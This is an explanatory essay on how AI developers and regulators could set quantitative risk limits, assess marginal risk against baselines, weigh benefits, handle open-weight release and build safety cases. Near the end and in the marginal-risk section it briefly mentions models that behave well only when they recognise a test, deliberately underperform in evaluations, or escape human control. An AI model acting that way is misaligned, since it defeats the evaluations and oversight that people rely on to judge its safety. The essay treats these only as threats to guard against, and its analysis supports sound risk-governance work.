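Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate that the aviation limit equals one catastrophic failure in 114,155 years of flight by a single aircraft. Nobody can observe a new design for that long before certifying it, so engineers calculate the rate from the failure rates of individual parts, which they can test. A language model has no parts that can be tested this way, and most of the harms in question depend on people who will look for ways around any safeguards. So an AI regulator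 could set a limit in the same form without being able to check whether a model meets it.

Where there are two limits, as in the UK nuclear rules, operators must keep any risk between them "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. They must keep reducing it until the cost of further measures would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. A nuclear plant with a risk of 1 in 100,000 is below the level the regulator forbids outright, but its operator can't stop there if a cheap improvement is available. The principle comes from a British law of 1974 and has spread to shipping and aerospace. Critics say it is vague, encourages excessive caution and stifles innovation.

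OpenAI's requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk resembles this middle band. But it sets no upper limit above which the company would have to hold back a model even after doing everything practicable to reduce the risk.

A single pair of numbers can't cover accidents of every size, so many regulators draw a line on a graph of frequency (*F*) against number of deaths (*N*), called an F/N curve. The line separates acceptable from unacceptable combinations, and its slope reflects how much worse the regulator considers one large accident than many small ones. In the Dutch nuclear industry, the limit is 1 in 100,000 per year for 10 deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths and 1 in a billion for 1,000 deaths. Each tenfold increase in deaths makes the limit a hundred times stricter. If the regulator cared only about the expected number of deaths, it would make the limit ten times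 stricter at each step, and would allow 1,000 deaths at 1 in 10 million. The slope matters a great deal for AI because most of the concern is about rare and very large harms. A regulator as averse to large accidents as the Dutch one would require far stronger protection against a pandemic than against many small attacks that killed the same number of people on average.

### Whether the limit should decide

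For Koessler and colleagues, the first advantage of limits on estimated risk is that they address what the public cares about. A developer doesn't bear most of the harm from an attack its model makes possible, and a limit on that harm makes the developer take it into account. A common unit, such as expected deaths, also lets a developer compare biology with cybersecurity and spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm. They admit that a developer could get the same benefit from risk estimates alone, but the limit is meant to ensure that someone acts on the estimates.

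A limit on harm also lets developers choose how to meet it. Safeguards for AI are changing quickly, so a regulator that requires particular ones could end up enforcing outdated methods. If it limits only the risk, developers have a reason to look for cheaper or better safeguards. But the regulator then has to check every developer's estimate, and may have to produce its own. Neither developers nor governments have all the information needed for an estimate. Developers know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about malicious actors and society's weak points. In the worked example, Δ*p* and *s* would come mostly from the developer and *n* mostly from the government.

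Koessler and colleagues still see unreliable estimates as the main limitation of the approach. Models and expert judgement work badly for rare, extreme events and can't include dangers that nobody has thought of. Better methods could help, as could records of near misses and small-scale harm.

The limit also gives developers a reason to make these estimates too low. In the worked example, a developer that successfully argued for an estimate of one attempt a year instead of five could release the model without any safeguards. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the work among outside assessors. For a biological attack, separate assessors would estimate how much the model helps with coming up with the idea, acquiring the material, producing more of it, preparing it and releasing it. This would make it harder for any one assessor to aim for a convenient total, though whoever combines the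 estimates would still have some influence over the result.

Another objection is that the maker of a general-purpose model, like a supplier of electricity, can't foresee every use and shouldn't have to answer for all of them. Koessler and colleagues consider this a reason to specify which effects count, as courts do when they decide how far responsibility for an accident extends. They think a limit is most justified where a single event could do great damage and no other company between the developer and the attacker could be held responsible.

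Finally, any limit requires judgements about how much a life is worth, how much future generations matter and how cautious to be when little is known, and people disagree about all three. But companies already make these judgements whenever they release a model, usually without stating them, so refusing to set a limit doesn't avoid them.

For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues want estimated-risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. A company that uses them to set capability thresholds should also consider expert judgement and general principles of safe design, such as several independent layers of protection. If the estimates suggested that a capability threshold allowed too much risk, the company could still keep it because the capability was very beneficial or because it had good reasons to distrust the estimates. A company could also compare a particular model's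 estimated risk directly with the limit. If the estimate exceeded the limit, the company might notify the board or the regulator, who might have a veto, or run further tests with outside evaluators.

This advice is sensible while estimates are so poor, since a strict rule would make major decisions depend on guesses about *n*. But it gives up much of the protection against motivated reasoning that was one reason to have a limit. A company allowed to set aside estimates it distrusts will probably distrust inconvenient ones more often. Giving a regulator the veto would largely solve this problem, but notifying the company's own board would not.

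### Choosing the number

Someone has to specify what a limit covers before choosing its level, because a limit that covers more ways of causing harm can be higher. US rules for rocket launches used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator replaced them with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined, which is about the sum of the old limits. An AI developer with ten separate limits of 1 in 10,000, one for each type of attack, would be accepting a total risk of up to 1 in 1,000.

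The period over which harm is counted also matters. Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months would fit companies' planning, but point out that developing a biological weapon can take several years. A limit on harm within a year of release would therefore miss most of the risk from a model that helps with the early stages. As for territory, US nuclear rules address the risk to individuals within one mile of a plant and to the population within fifty miles. AI companies offer their models worldwide and a cyberattack can hit a computer anywhere, so a limit on AI risk may have to cover the whole world.

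A threshold also needs a rule for which harms to attribute to the model. A minimal condition is that the harm would not have happened without the model, but that could make a developer responsible for an enormous number of remote effects. One option is to count only direct effects, which would include harm to users and harm by malicious actors but exclude harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI. For existing dangers such as cyberattacks, the limit would normally apply to the increase over some baseline, and choosing the baseline is itself a problem. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating the increase as an absolute amount, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

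Regulators have chosen the level of the threshold in three main ways. Some look at the risks people already accept, for instance when driving. This bases the level on real behaviour, but drivers choose the risk and benefit from the journey, whereas people who die in an attack planned with an AI model may never have used one.

Most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries. Many of them set the acceptable risk of death for an individual at 1 in a million per year, and Koessler and colleagues think that copying may explain the agreement. If so, the agreement is weak evidence that the number is right. Regulators agree much less about accidents that kill many people. For 1,000 deaths, the risk they accept ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year, a factor of 100,000. Some of this may reflect differences between the activities, since the lenient British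 limit is for transporting dangerous substances and the strict Swiss limit is for fixed installations and tunnels. Still, anyone who wants a strict or a lenient limit for AI can find a precedent. If the regulator in the worked example adopted the British figure, the capability threshold would be an added 1 in 5 million per attempt. With the Swiss figure it would be 1 in 500 billion, and no one could tell whether a model was above or below either threshold.

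The remaining method is cost-benefit analysis, which few regulators have carried out systematically. Shipping regulators are an exception. They used company revenue as a measure of benefit and calculated the revenue per death in aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record. They then applied the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues think AI may need such an analysis because its benefits may be unlike those of any other industry, though they note that revenue would leave out many of these benefits, such as scientific advances.

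Ziosi and colleagues are more sceptical of cost-benefit analysis. They argue that it is poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under great uncertainty, and that it deals badly with effects on public goods and with harms that are hard to quantify. One alternative they mention is robust decision making, which planners use for climate change and disasters. Analysts test each option against many possible futures and look for one that does acceptably in most of them. This avoids depending on a single estimate of *n*, but no one has shown that it works for frontier AI, and somebody would still have to decide what counts as acceptable.

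Whatever the method, the limit also has to allow for error, since a stricter limit lowers the chance of letting through an unsafe model but raises the chance of holding back a safe one. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety when the harm is more serious and irreversible, which for mass-casualty attacks would mean accepting quite a few false alarms.

### Estimating the risk of cyberattacks

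SaferAI, the organisation behind the methodology paper by Murray and colleagues, has made the most detailed attempts to produce the necessary estimates. The paper's co-authors include Siméon Campos and Henry Papadatos, whose earlier framework depends on a link between test scores and harm that the new method aims to supply.

The method starts with a particular kind of attacker, target and attack. Analysts then estimate four quantities, first without AI and then with it:

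expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

To estimate the chance that an attack succeeds, analysts divide it into its necessary steps. They estimate the chance of completing each step, given that the attacker has completed the one before, and multiply the results. This is more informative than a single guess because it can show which step AI helps with most. But the errors multiply too, so if analysts overestimate the chance of each of five steps by a fifth, they overestimate the chance of the whole attack by a factor of about 2.5. Dividing the attack into detailed steps can also make the model miss routes that an expert would have included without thinking about them.

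To account for AI, the analysts order a benchmark's tasks by difficulty. They ask experts to suppose that a given task is the hardest one a language model can reliably do, and to estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to that model would be to complete this step of the attack. The experts answer for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which gives a curve relating benchmark performance to each quantity in the formula. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between the lowest and highest. They discuss their answers as a group and then revise them. A computer draws thousands of random values from the resulting ranges and calculates the damage for each draw, which produces a distribution of possible damage.

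High estimates can matter more than best guesses. For quantities with no natural maximum, such as the number of attackers, the analysts use a distribution whose mean is (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6, where *a* is the lowest possible value, *m* the most likely and *b* the highest. Suppose an expert's most likely figure for the attempts in the worked example is 2 a year, with a minimum of 1 and a maximum of 27. The mean is then 6. Using the mean instead of the most likely figure raises the share of the model's help that safeguards would have to stop from 50% to 83%.

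Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine cyberattack scenarios. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who took part were asked about one scenario, in which a moderately capable group attacks small and medium-sized companies with ransomware (malware that locks a victim's data until the victim pays). That scenario alone could require 50 sets of estimates from each expert in each round. To cover all nine scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five imaginary experts, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible ones.

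In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of late 2025 increased the estimated risk, and systems that could do all the benchmark tasks increased it considerably further. No single factor accounted for most of the increase. In some scenarios AI mainly allowed more attacks, and in others it made them more likely to succeed or more damaging. Neither weak nor strong attackers consistently benefited more from AI.

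These results are very uncertain. Experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chances of success, and their disagreement about these quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. One expert estimated that a quantity would be a third of its no-AI baseline if attackers had AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. The language model's estimates of probabilities differed from the human ones by only 6% on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. For the ransomware scenario as a whole, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times the language model's.

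A tenfold disagreement makes a limit useless as a strict rule. In the worked example, the estimate of 5 in 10,000 might then be 0.5 or 50. The developer would need no safeguards at 0.5 but would have to stop 98% of the help at 50. The human experts' results also had such a long tail that the average damage was higher than the damage in three-quarters of the simulated outcomes. Whether a model exceeded a limit on expected damage would therefore depend mostly on the most extreme estimates. A limit on the chance of exceeding a set amount, like the $500 million in the example from Campos and colleagues, is less sensitive to those estimates because it doesn't matter how far above that amount the worst cases go.

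Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and present them as a starting point for criticism. This is reasonable, because experts who disagree about a specific quantity, such as the number of attackers, know what evidence to look for, while those who disagree about whether a model is "significantly" dangerous may not know why. The numbers are less useful for testing the method, since there is little data on the actual damage from AI-assisted attacks to compare them with. In one check, the researchers secretly falsified three of twelve baseline probabilities and sent them to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three false ones. That suggests experts can spot a bad estimate of ordinary cybercrime, where they have experience, but it is little evidence that they can do the same for AI models that don't exist yet.

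Biology is harder still. Murray and colleagues note in the methodology paper that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper bound on the risk, but the bound is loose. For instance, fifty years without an attack would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a constant attack rate above about 6% a year, which is 600 times the limit in the worked example.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) expected this kind of difficulty in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, which comes from a cybersecurity centre at the University of California, Berkeley, and draws on a literature review and two workshops. They warn that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may suggest "a very broad plausible range" instead of a clear line. They recommend setting "good, not perfect" thresholds with margins of safety, adding qualitative assessments where the numbers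 are weak, and erring on the side of safety. For the tenfold disagreement above, this would mean planning for something closer to 50 in 10,000 than to 5 in 10,000. A developer might reply that almost any model would fail on the worst plausible estimate, and the recommendation to err on the side of safety doesn't settle how far to go.

Raman and colleagues also want thresholds to cover more kinds of harm. Their first draft dealt with capabilities that malicious people could use, but after the workshops they added large-scale discrimination, economic disruption and other harms that build up gradually. It is hard to set a limit on the estimated risk of these harms. One can count attacks per year, but it is unclear what it would mean to count occurrences of "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms", which is part of their definition of intolerable risk. SaferAI doesn't claim that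 its method works for diffuse harms such as disruption of the labour market. Capability thresholds don't handle these harms any better, because testing a model's abilities reveals little about how institutions will use it.

### A survey of 272 experts

An MIT survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), did ask for numbers across this wider range. It questioned 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk, in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the global collapse of democracy. Between rounds, the experts saw one another's ratings and reasons and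 could change their answers.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments take no new measures against AI risks. The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Mean chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
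| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

When the experts considered a future with "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures, the first two figures fell to about 12%, and all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more. Each expert had to imagine what those measures would be, so the drop doesn't show how well any particular safeguard works.

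Saeri and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk-management frameworks. Spread evenly, that chance is about 2% a year, or 200 times the British upper limit for an accident that kills 1,000 people. Even if the experts' estimates were ten times too high, the risk would still be well above that limit. The comparison is rough because the limit applies to deaths from one kind of activity, whereas the survey covers AI worldwide and includes purely financial catastrophes. Cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year by some estimates, so $100 billion in losses is a much lower threshold for catastrophe than a million deaths.

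There are also good reasons to think the figures are too high. The participants were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and each rated only the risks in their own field. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be more worried than others, and that domain experts making long-range forecasts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Earlier forecasting tournaments produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though for far worse catastrophes, in one case 800 million deaths. The confidence intervals don't reflect any of this. They show only how much the average rating for each risk, given by between 34 and 163 people, might have changed with a different sample of similar experts. The 24 probabilities also can't be added together, because one catastrophe could fall under several categories.

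The survey is therefore better as evidence that many specialists consider the overall risk too high than as a measurement of that risk. A developer deciding whether to release a model would also need to know how much risk that model adds, and the survey included no question about that.

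## Deciding by comparison: marginal risk and the weighing of benefits

How much risk a model adds depends on what people could already do without it. The marginal risk of a model is the risk with the model minus the risk at a chosen baseline, for instance a world with search engines but no modern AI:

*M* = *R*(with the model) − *R*(baseline)

Suppose the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack is 10 in 10,000 at the baseline and 12 in 10,000 with the model. The marginal risk is then 2 in 10,000 a year. A developer could also call this a 20% increase, but a 20% limit would allow ten times as much added risk if the baseline rose tenfold. This is another reason to state the increase as an absolute amount.

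### The case for comparison

Withholding a model prevents only the harm that people couldn't cause without it. If a new model can explain a step in making a weapon, but a textbook and three rival models explain it equally well, withholding the new model barely hinders an attacker while stopping everyone else from using it for medicine, programming or teaching.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, applied this reasoning to models whose weights anyone can download. As summarised in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), their method has an analyst specify the threat, then assess how large it already is without open models and how well existing defences deal with it. The analyst then gathers evidence of what open release adds and how hard that would be to defend against, and finally states the uncertainties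 and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found the evidence lacking for many of the dangers attributed to open models.

They did see added risks from open models. One they considered new was that people had fine-tuned such models to make fake intimate images of specific people. Another was that AI-generated images of child abuse could overwhelm the police. Their finding also concerned the models of early 2024, and no search engine offers anything like Astra's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws.

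Marginal risk is also generally easier to measure than total risk, as Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief. The expected harm from misuse depends on the number of attackers, which experts can hardly agree on. But if testers find that a new model gives people no more help with misuse than an existing one does, the added harm is zero however many attackers there are. The developer needs to estimate their number only if the new model helps more.

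Many developers assess risk by comparison. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* lists heightened marginal risk first among the features that qualify a danger for a frontier safety framework, and excludes models that are merely "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". In October 2025, Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with published frameworks, at least six of which referred to risk relative to competitors' models.

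Meta used to take the comparison especially far. Its *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, such as an attack with a biological weapon. According to Williams and colleagues, a model reached the critical threshold only if the scenario would not occur without "this particular model". If two companies had equally dangerous models, neither model would have met that test.

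Meta replaced the document in April 2026, as it announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a model reaches the High threshold if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario. Meta then deploys the model only if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower. One of the two ways to reach the Critical threshold still includes the words "uniquely enable".

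Meta still makes a comparison, but with a different baseline. Its framework covers only "net new" outcomes, which people can't currently achieve at the same scale or cost using existing tools without general-purpose AI. The Frontier Model Forum had described Meta's earlier approach as counting other frontier models among the existing tools. Under the new baseline, an outcome can count as net new even if a rival's model already makes it possible.

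### Choosing the baseline

The choice of baseline can decide the result. In the invented figures below, a new model can do anything harmful that older models can. Once its developer releases it, the yearly chance of an attack is 16 in 10,000, whatever else is available.

| Baseline | Risk at the baseline, per 10,000 a year | Marginal risk of the new model, per 10,000 a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No modern AI | 10 | 6 |
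| Rivals' current models | 13 | 3 |
| All current models, including the developer's own | 14 | 2 |
| Models that rivals will probably release soon | 15.5 | 0.5 |

With a limit of 1 in 10,000, the developer could release the model without safeguards only by using the last baseline. That baseline rests on a forecast that can be self-fulfilling, since two developers who each expect the other to release a dangerous model may both do so. Including the developer's own models in the baseline has a different drawback, because each release raises the baseline for the next one.

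Developers and testers use several of these baselines. For biological weapons, OpenAI and Anthropic compare a model with the technology of a fixed past year, while Microsoft considers what current open-weight models can do. Others compare a model with its predecessor or with human performance. Two companies that both report a low marginal risk can therefore mean different things. Ziosi and colleagues object that the lack of a shared baseline, together with comparisons against competitors, can create a false sense of safety.

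Comparing a model with its rivals also assumes that attackers treat the models as interchangeable, which Williams and colleagues doubt. An attacker may not know which model is most helpful, or may find it hard to switch, especially from a company's online service to an open model that needs its own hardware. Two models with different strengths may also be more useful together than either alone. If a well-known company removes its safeguards because an obscure model has none, it may help attackers who would never have found that model.

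The argument from alternatives mostly fails for accidents. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, a second chatbot with the same fault exposes more people to it. Loss of control is similar. Williams and colleagues note that if one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, two such models could double the probability.

The LessWrong forum post *marginal risk is bs* rejects the whole concept of marginal risk as a justification for unacceptable risk-taking. It imagines a laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and asks whether similar behaviour by others would excuse it. But marginal risk, properly calculated, doesn't excuse the laboratory. When chances are this small, the combined chance is close to their sum, so a second laboratory as careless as the first adds almost a full percentage point to the monthly chance of a pandemic.

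The objection works better when the risks are very large. In reply to a commenter, the author imagines three developers, each with an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one causes a disaster is 99.2%, and it would still be 96% if one developer stopped. Each developer could therefore truthfully claim a marginal risk of about 3 percentage points even though disaster was almost certain.

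### How small increases add up

Small increases in risk can accumulate unnoticed if the baseline rises to include each new model. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a regulator lets each release add at most 1 in 10,000 to the annual chance of a mass-casualty attack, and that ten successive releases each add half that. No release breaks the limit, but together they raise the annual chance by 5 in 10,000.

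Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, and the Frontier Model Forum calls it "risk creep". European transport regulators use a similar rule, known by the French acronym GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. New trains often replace old ones, so the rule can keep total risk steady. New AI models are usually added to those already in use, so total risk can grow even if each model meets the same kind of rule.

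One remedy is to freeze the baseline at a date before the first release. In the example, the first two models would then be within the limit, and the third would exceed it by bringing the total added risk to 1.5 in 10,000. This works if each model gives attackers everything its predecessors did and a little more. If the ten models instead pose separate dangers, as with loss of control, each one assessed alone still adds only 0.5 in 10,000 to the frozen baseline, so all ten pass. To limit their combined risk, the regulator would have to compare the baseline with a world that contains all ten.

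A cap on the total would do that. If the cap were 2 in 10,000 above the frozen baseline, the first four releases would use it up. The fifth developer would have to add safeguards or wait, even though its model was no more dangerous than the first. Someone would also have to monitor the total and decide how to divide the cap among developers, which no single company can do for its rivals.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* makes a milder proposal that developers state whether their baseline includes modern AI, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers promise safeguards at least as strict as the industry's current standard and share enough information for others to check. All ten developers in the example could keep that promise and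 total risk would still rise by 5 in 10,000. Ziosi and colleagues treat the accumulation of risk as an open problem and don't recommend a solution.

A frozen baseline also has drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum warns that it could handicap careful developers while others carry on with weaker safeguards, and that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. If ten dangerous models are already available, withholding an eleventh that adds nothing new makes nobody safer. It therefore makes sense to use marginal risk to judge what withholding one model would achieve, and total risk to judge whether governments and developers need to reduce risk together.

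### Weighing benefits without a fixed limit

A developer can also compare benefits with harms directly, without setting a limit. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, which Williams and colleagues quote, allowed weaker security for a model's weights if the company judged that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the company also promised in that framework to balance safety with innovation but specified no method for doing so.

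One explicit method would be to release the model if *B* > *pL*, where *B* is the yearly benefit of release, *p* is the yearly chance of catastrophe that release adds, and *L* is the loss from a catastrophe. With invented figures of $2 billion for the benefit, $1 trillion for the loss and 1 in 10,000 for the added chance, the expected loss is $100 million and the developer releases the model. If the chance is ten times higher, the expected loss is $1 billion, still less than the benefit. If the loss is also ten times larger, the expected loss is $10 billion and the developer should withhold the model.

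This method can account for uncertainty about *p* by using an average. Suppose there is a 90% chance that *p* is 1 in 10,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 100. The average is about 1 in 900, and the expected loss rises to $1.09 billion. More than nine-tenths of that loss comes from the 1 in 100 case, which is probably the one with the least evidence. A developer who excludes that case because nobody can prove it leaves out most of the expected loss.

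The sum also leaves out who gains and who loses. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle from other industries, "globally at least equivalent", under which a risk can be acceptable if risk falls by at least as much elsewhere. A developer could use it to argue that a model that helps attackers also helps defenders fix at least as many flaws. Under this principle, commercial benefits can't make up for deaths, so it is a stricter test than *B* > *pL*.

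Advocates of precaution reply that nobody should make this calculation when the loss is irreversible and the probability is little more than a guess. They think the developer should have to wait until it has shown that the model is safe, because people can usually still get a model's benefits a year late but can't undo a catastrophe.

Taken strictly, this reply could forbid both releasing a model and withholding it. It rules out any action with an unknown chance of catastrophe, and withholding a model can also have terrible consequences, for instance if it would have helped scientists stop a pandemic. A weaker version avoids this problem by putting the burden of proof on the developer and requiring more evidence for actions that are harder to reverse. But that brings back some kind of limit, because the developer needs to know how much evidence is enough.

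### Open-weight release

A company can always publish the weights of a closed model later, but once it does, it can't recall the copies people have downloaded. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the developer can also no longer see how people use the model or stop anyone from passing on a version with the safeguards removed. Even well-meaning users can weaken the safeguards by accident when they train the model on their own data, and a later fix helps only those who choose to install it.

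The document comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open models. It gives substantial weight to the benefits of open models. Researchers can study an open model's internal workings and check its developer's claims. Hospitals can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and speakers of neglected languages can adapt the model themselves instead of waiting for a company to do it. Open models also spread control of AI beyond a few companies and countries. Tse and colleagues nevertheless hold that these benefits don't by themselves settle whether to release a particular frontier model.

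The earlier figures show why it matters that a release can't be reversed, even to someone who accepts cost-benefit analysis. Suppose open weights bring $2 billion a year in benefits for ten years, with the same 10% chance that the model is the dangerous kind. If the developer publishes the weights at once, the expected gain is about $9.1 billion. If it instead keeps them private for a year, learns which kind of model it has, and publishes only if the model is the safer kind, the expected gain is about $15.4 billion, leaving aside the effects of the private year. This gain is larger even though the developer gives up a year of benefits.

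Waiting has this advantage only if the developer learns something in that year. If it learns nothing and publishes anyway, it has lost about $0.9 billion. Tse and colleagues point out that even companies that keep their weights private see only a small part of what customers do with their models. Waiting also achieves much less if a rival publishes an equally capable model in the meantime.

OpenAI used comparison to assess gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), it gave more weight than in earlier releases to the harm the model would add beyond what existing technology already made possible, because it would have few ways to intervene once the model was out. It compared gpt-oss with closed models and with three open ones, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It did not first train those three for harmful tasks, although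 an attacker could have. The baseline was therefore probably too low, which would make gpt-oss seem to add more risk than it did.

Tse and colleagues instead conclude from this lack of control that developers of open models should set the capability thresholds that trigger action more conservatively, because a capability is more likely to be misused when nobody can monitor or block users. They add that the largest models still take substantial computing power and expertise to run and retrain, so for now this risk comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. The two approaches are compatible, since a developer can compare its model with existing ones and still require a wider margin of safety before publishing the weights.

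When a new model's risk is compared with that of today's models, the first developer to release a dangerous capability faces a stricter test than those who follow. If that first model is closed, its developer can withdraw it, and the baseline can fall again. But an open model can't be withdrawn, so the baseline stays up and every later developer can correctly say that its own model adds little risk.

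## Deciding case by case: safety cases

Under a capability threshold, a developer can release a model unless testers find that it has crossed a line. A rule that requires a safety case reverses the burden of proof, so the developer has to show that the model is safe enough in a specific setting before going ahead. The two rules usually agree when the tests give a clear answer. When the tests are inconclusive, the developer can release the model under the threshold but not under the safety case rule. A developer that adds safeguards because it can't rule out that its model has crossed a threshold, as OpenAI did with Astra in August, has already moved part of the way toward a safety case rule.

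The UK AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, defined a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". Anthropic adopted this definition in 2024, when it published sketches of possible safety cases. The setting is part of the claim, so a safety case for a chatbot that runs behind its company's filters doesn't justify publishing the chatbot's weights.

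In a safety case, a system can count as safe and still carry some risk. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a paper on how developers could use the method for the most capable models, treats "safe enough" as meaning that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. Anthropic thought that a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible, and that a case should ideally conclude that the probability of catastrophe is below some limit.

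### Origins in other industries

British nuclear operators have to justify the safety of their plants to the regulator in safety cases. The method spread to offshore oil after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended that every offshore operator submit a safety case, and this became law in 1992. Until then, regulators had relied mostly on detailed rules, and an operator could follow all of them and still overlook a danger specific to its own platform. Writing a safety case requires the operator to look for such dangers.

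Safety cases can also fail badly. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had completed a safety case for the Nimrod shortly before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 found that the engineers had missed the design flaws that caused the fire, partly because they assumed from the start that an aircraft with thirty years of service was safe.

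AI developers also have much less to build on than nuclear engineers do. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) cited nuclear power as an industry that routinely carries out extensive risk assessments, and warned that AI research could take decades to reach a mature understanding of its risks. He wanted companies to start with rough "if-then commitments", such as capability thresholds, and keep revising them. He suggested that critics focus less on a lack of rigour than on how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions they list.

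This is a reasonable way to start with thresholds, but it works less well for safety cases. A vague threshold can still make a company stop and investigate, while a vague safety case gives it a reason to carry on. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still described the debate about safety cases for frontier AI as "nascent", so developers are adopting the method before specialists have settled what a good case looks like.

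### How the argument fits together

*Safety cases for frontier AI* divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives are what the developer has to show, and the scope is the system and setting the case covers. The argument is usually a tree with the main claim at the top, for instance that a chatbot adds an acceptably small risk of a biological attack. The developer divides this claim into sub-claims, and divides those again, until each is specific enough to support with evidence such as a test result. The developer also writes down the assumptions that connect the evidence to the claims, and answers challenges that a critic might raise.

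Work from 2024 describes three main ways to support a top claim. A developer can argue that the system cannot cause the harm, that safeguards would prevent it, or that people can trust the system not to cause it. In an early paper on safety cases for AI, Clymer and colleagues added that people might eventually defer to AI advisers that had proved credible.

The simplest argument is from incapability, which a developer makes when it finds that a model is below a capability threshold. This argument stops working as models become more capable. The developer must then rely on safeguards, which someone may get around, or on the model's good behaviour, which is harder to establish because a model may behave well only when it recognises a test.

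A safety case can be weaker than any of its parts. If a top claim depends on three independent sub-claims, each with a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is about 73%. A developer can compensate by finding a second argument for the same top claim. If that argument also has a 73% chance of being sound, and the two are independent, the chance that both fail is about 7%. But the two arguments often won't be independent. For example, an argument that a model lacks dangerous capabilities and an argument that it is trustworthy may both assume that the model didn't deliberately underperform in tests. If that assumption is false, both can fail.

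### A short case for a chatbot

The following safety case is about biological misuse and uses the same invented numbers as the worked example of a limit on estimated risk. A company wants to offer a chatbot through its own website. Its top claim is that the chatbot, when used there with its safeguards on, raises the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack by at most 1 in 10,000. The company supports this claim with three sub-claims.

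| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People make at most five attempts a year | Government intelligence and records of past attempts | The chatbot doesn't inspire more people to try |
| Without safeguards, the chatbot would raise each attempt's chance of success by at most 1 in 10,000 | Uplift studies of separate steps, combined by experts | The testers got the most out of the chatbot that an attacker could |
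| Safeguards stop at least 90% of this help | Persistent attempts by experts to obtain forbidden help | Attackers can use the chatbot only through the website |

If all three sub-claims are true, the added risk is at most 0.5 in 10,000 a year, as before. This is half the limit, so the case would still hold if the testers had underestimated the chatbot's help by a factor of two, but not by a factor of three.

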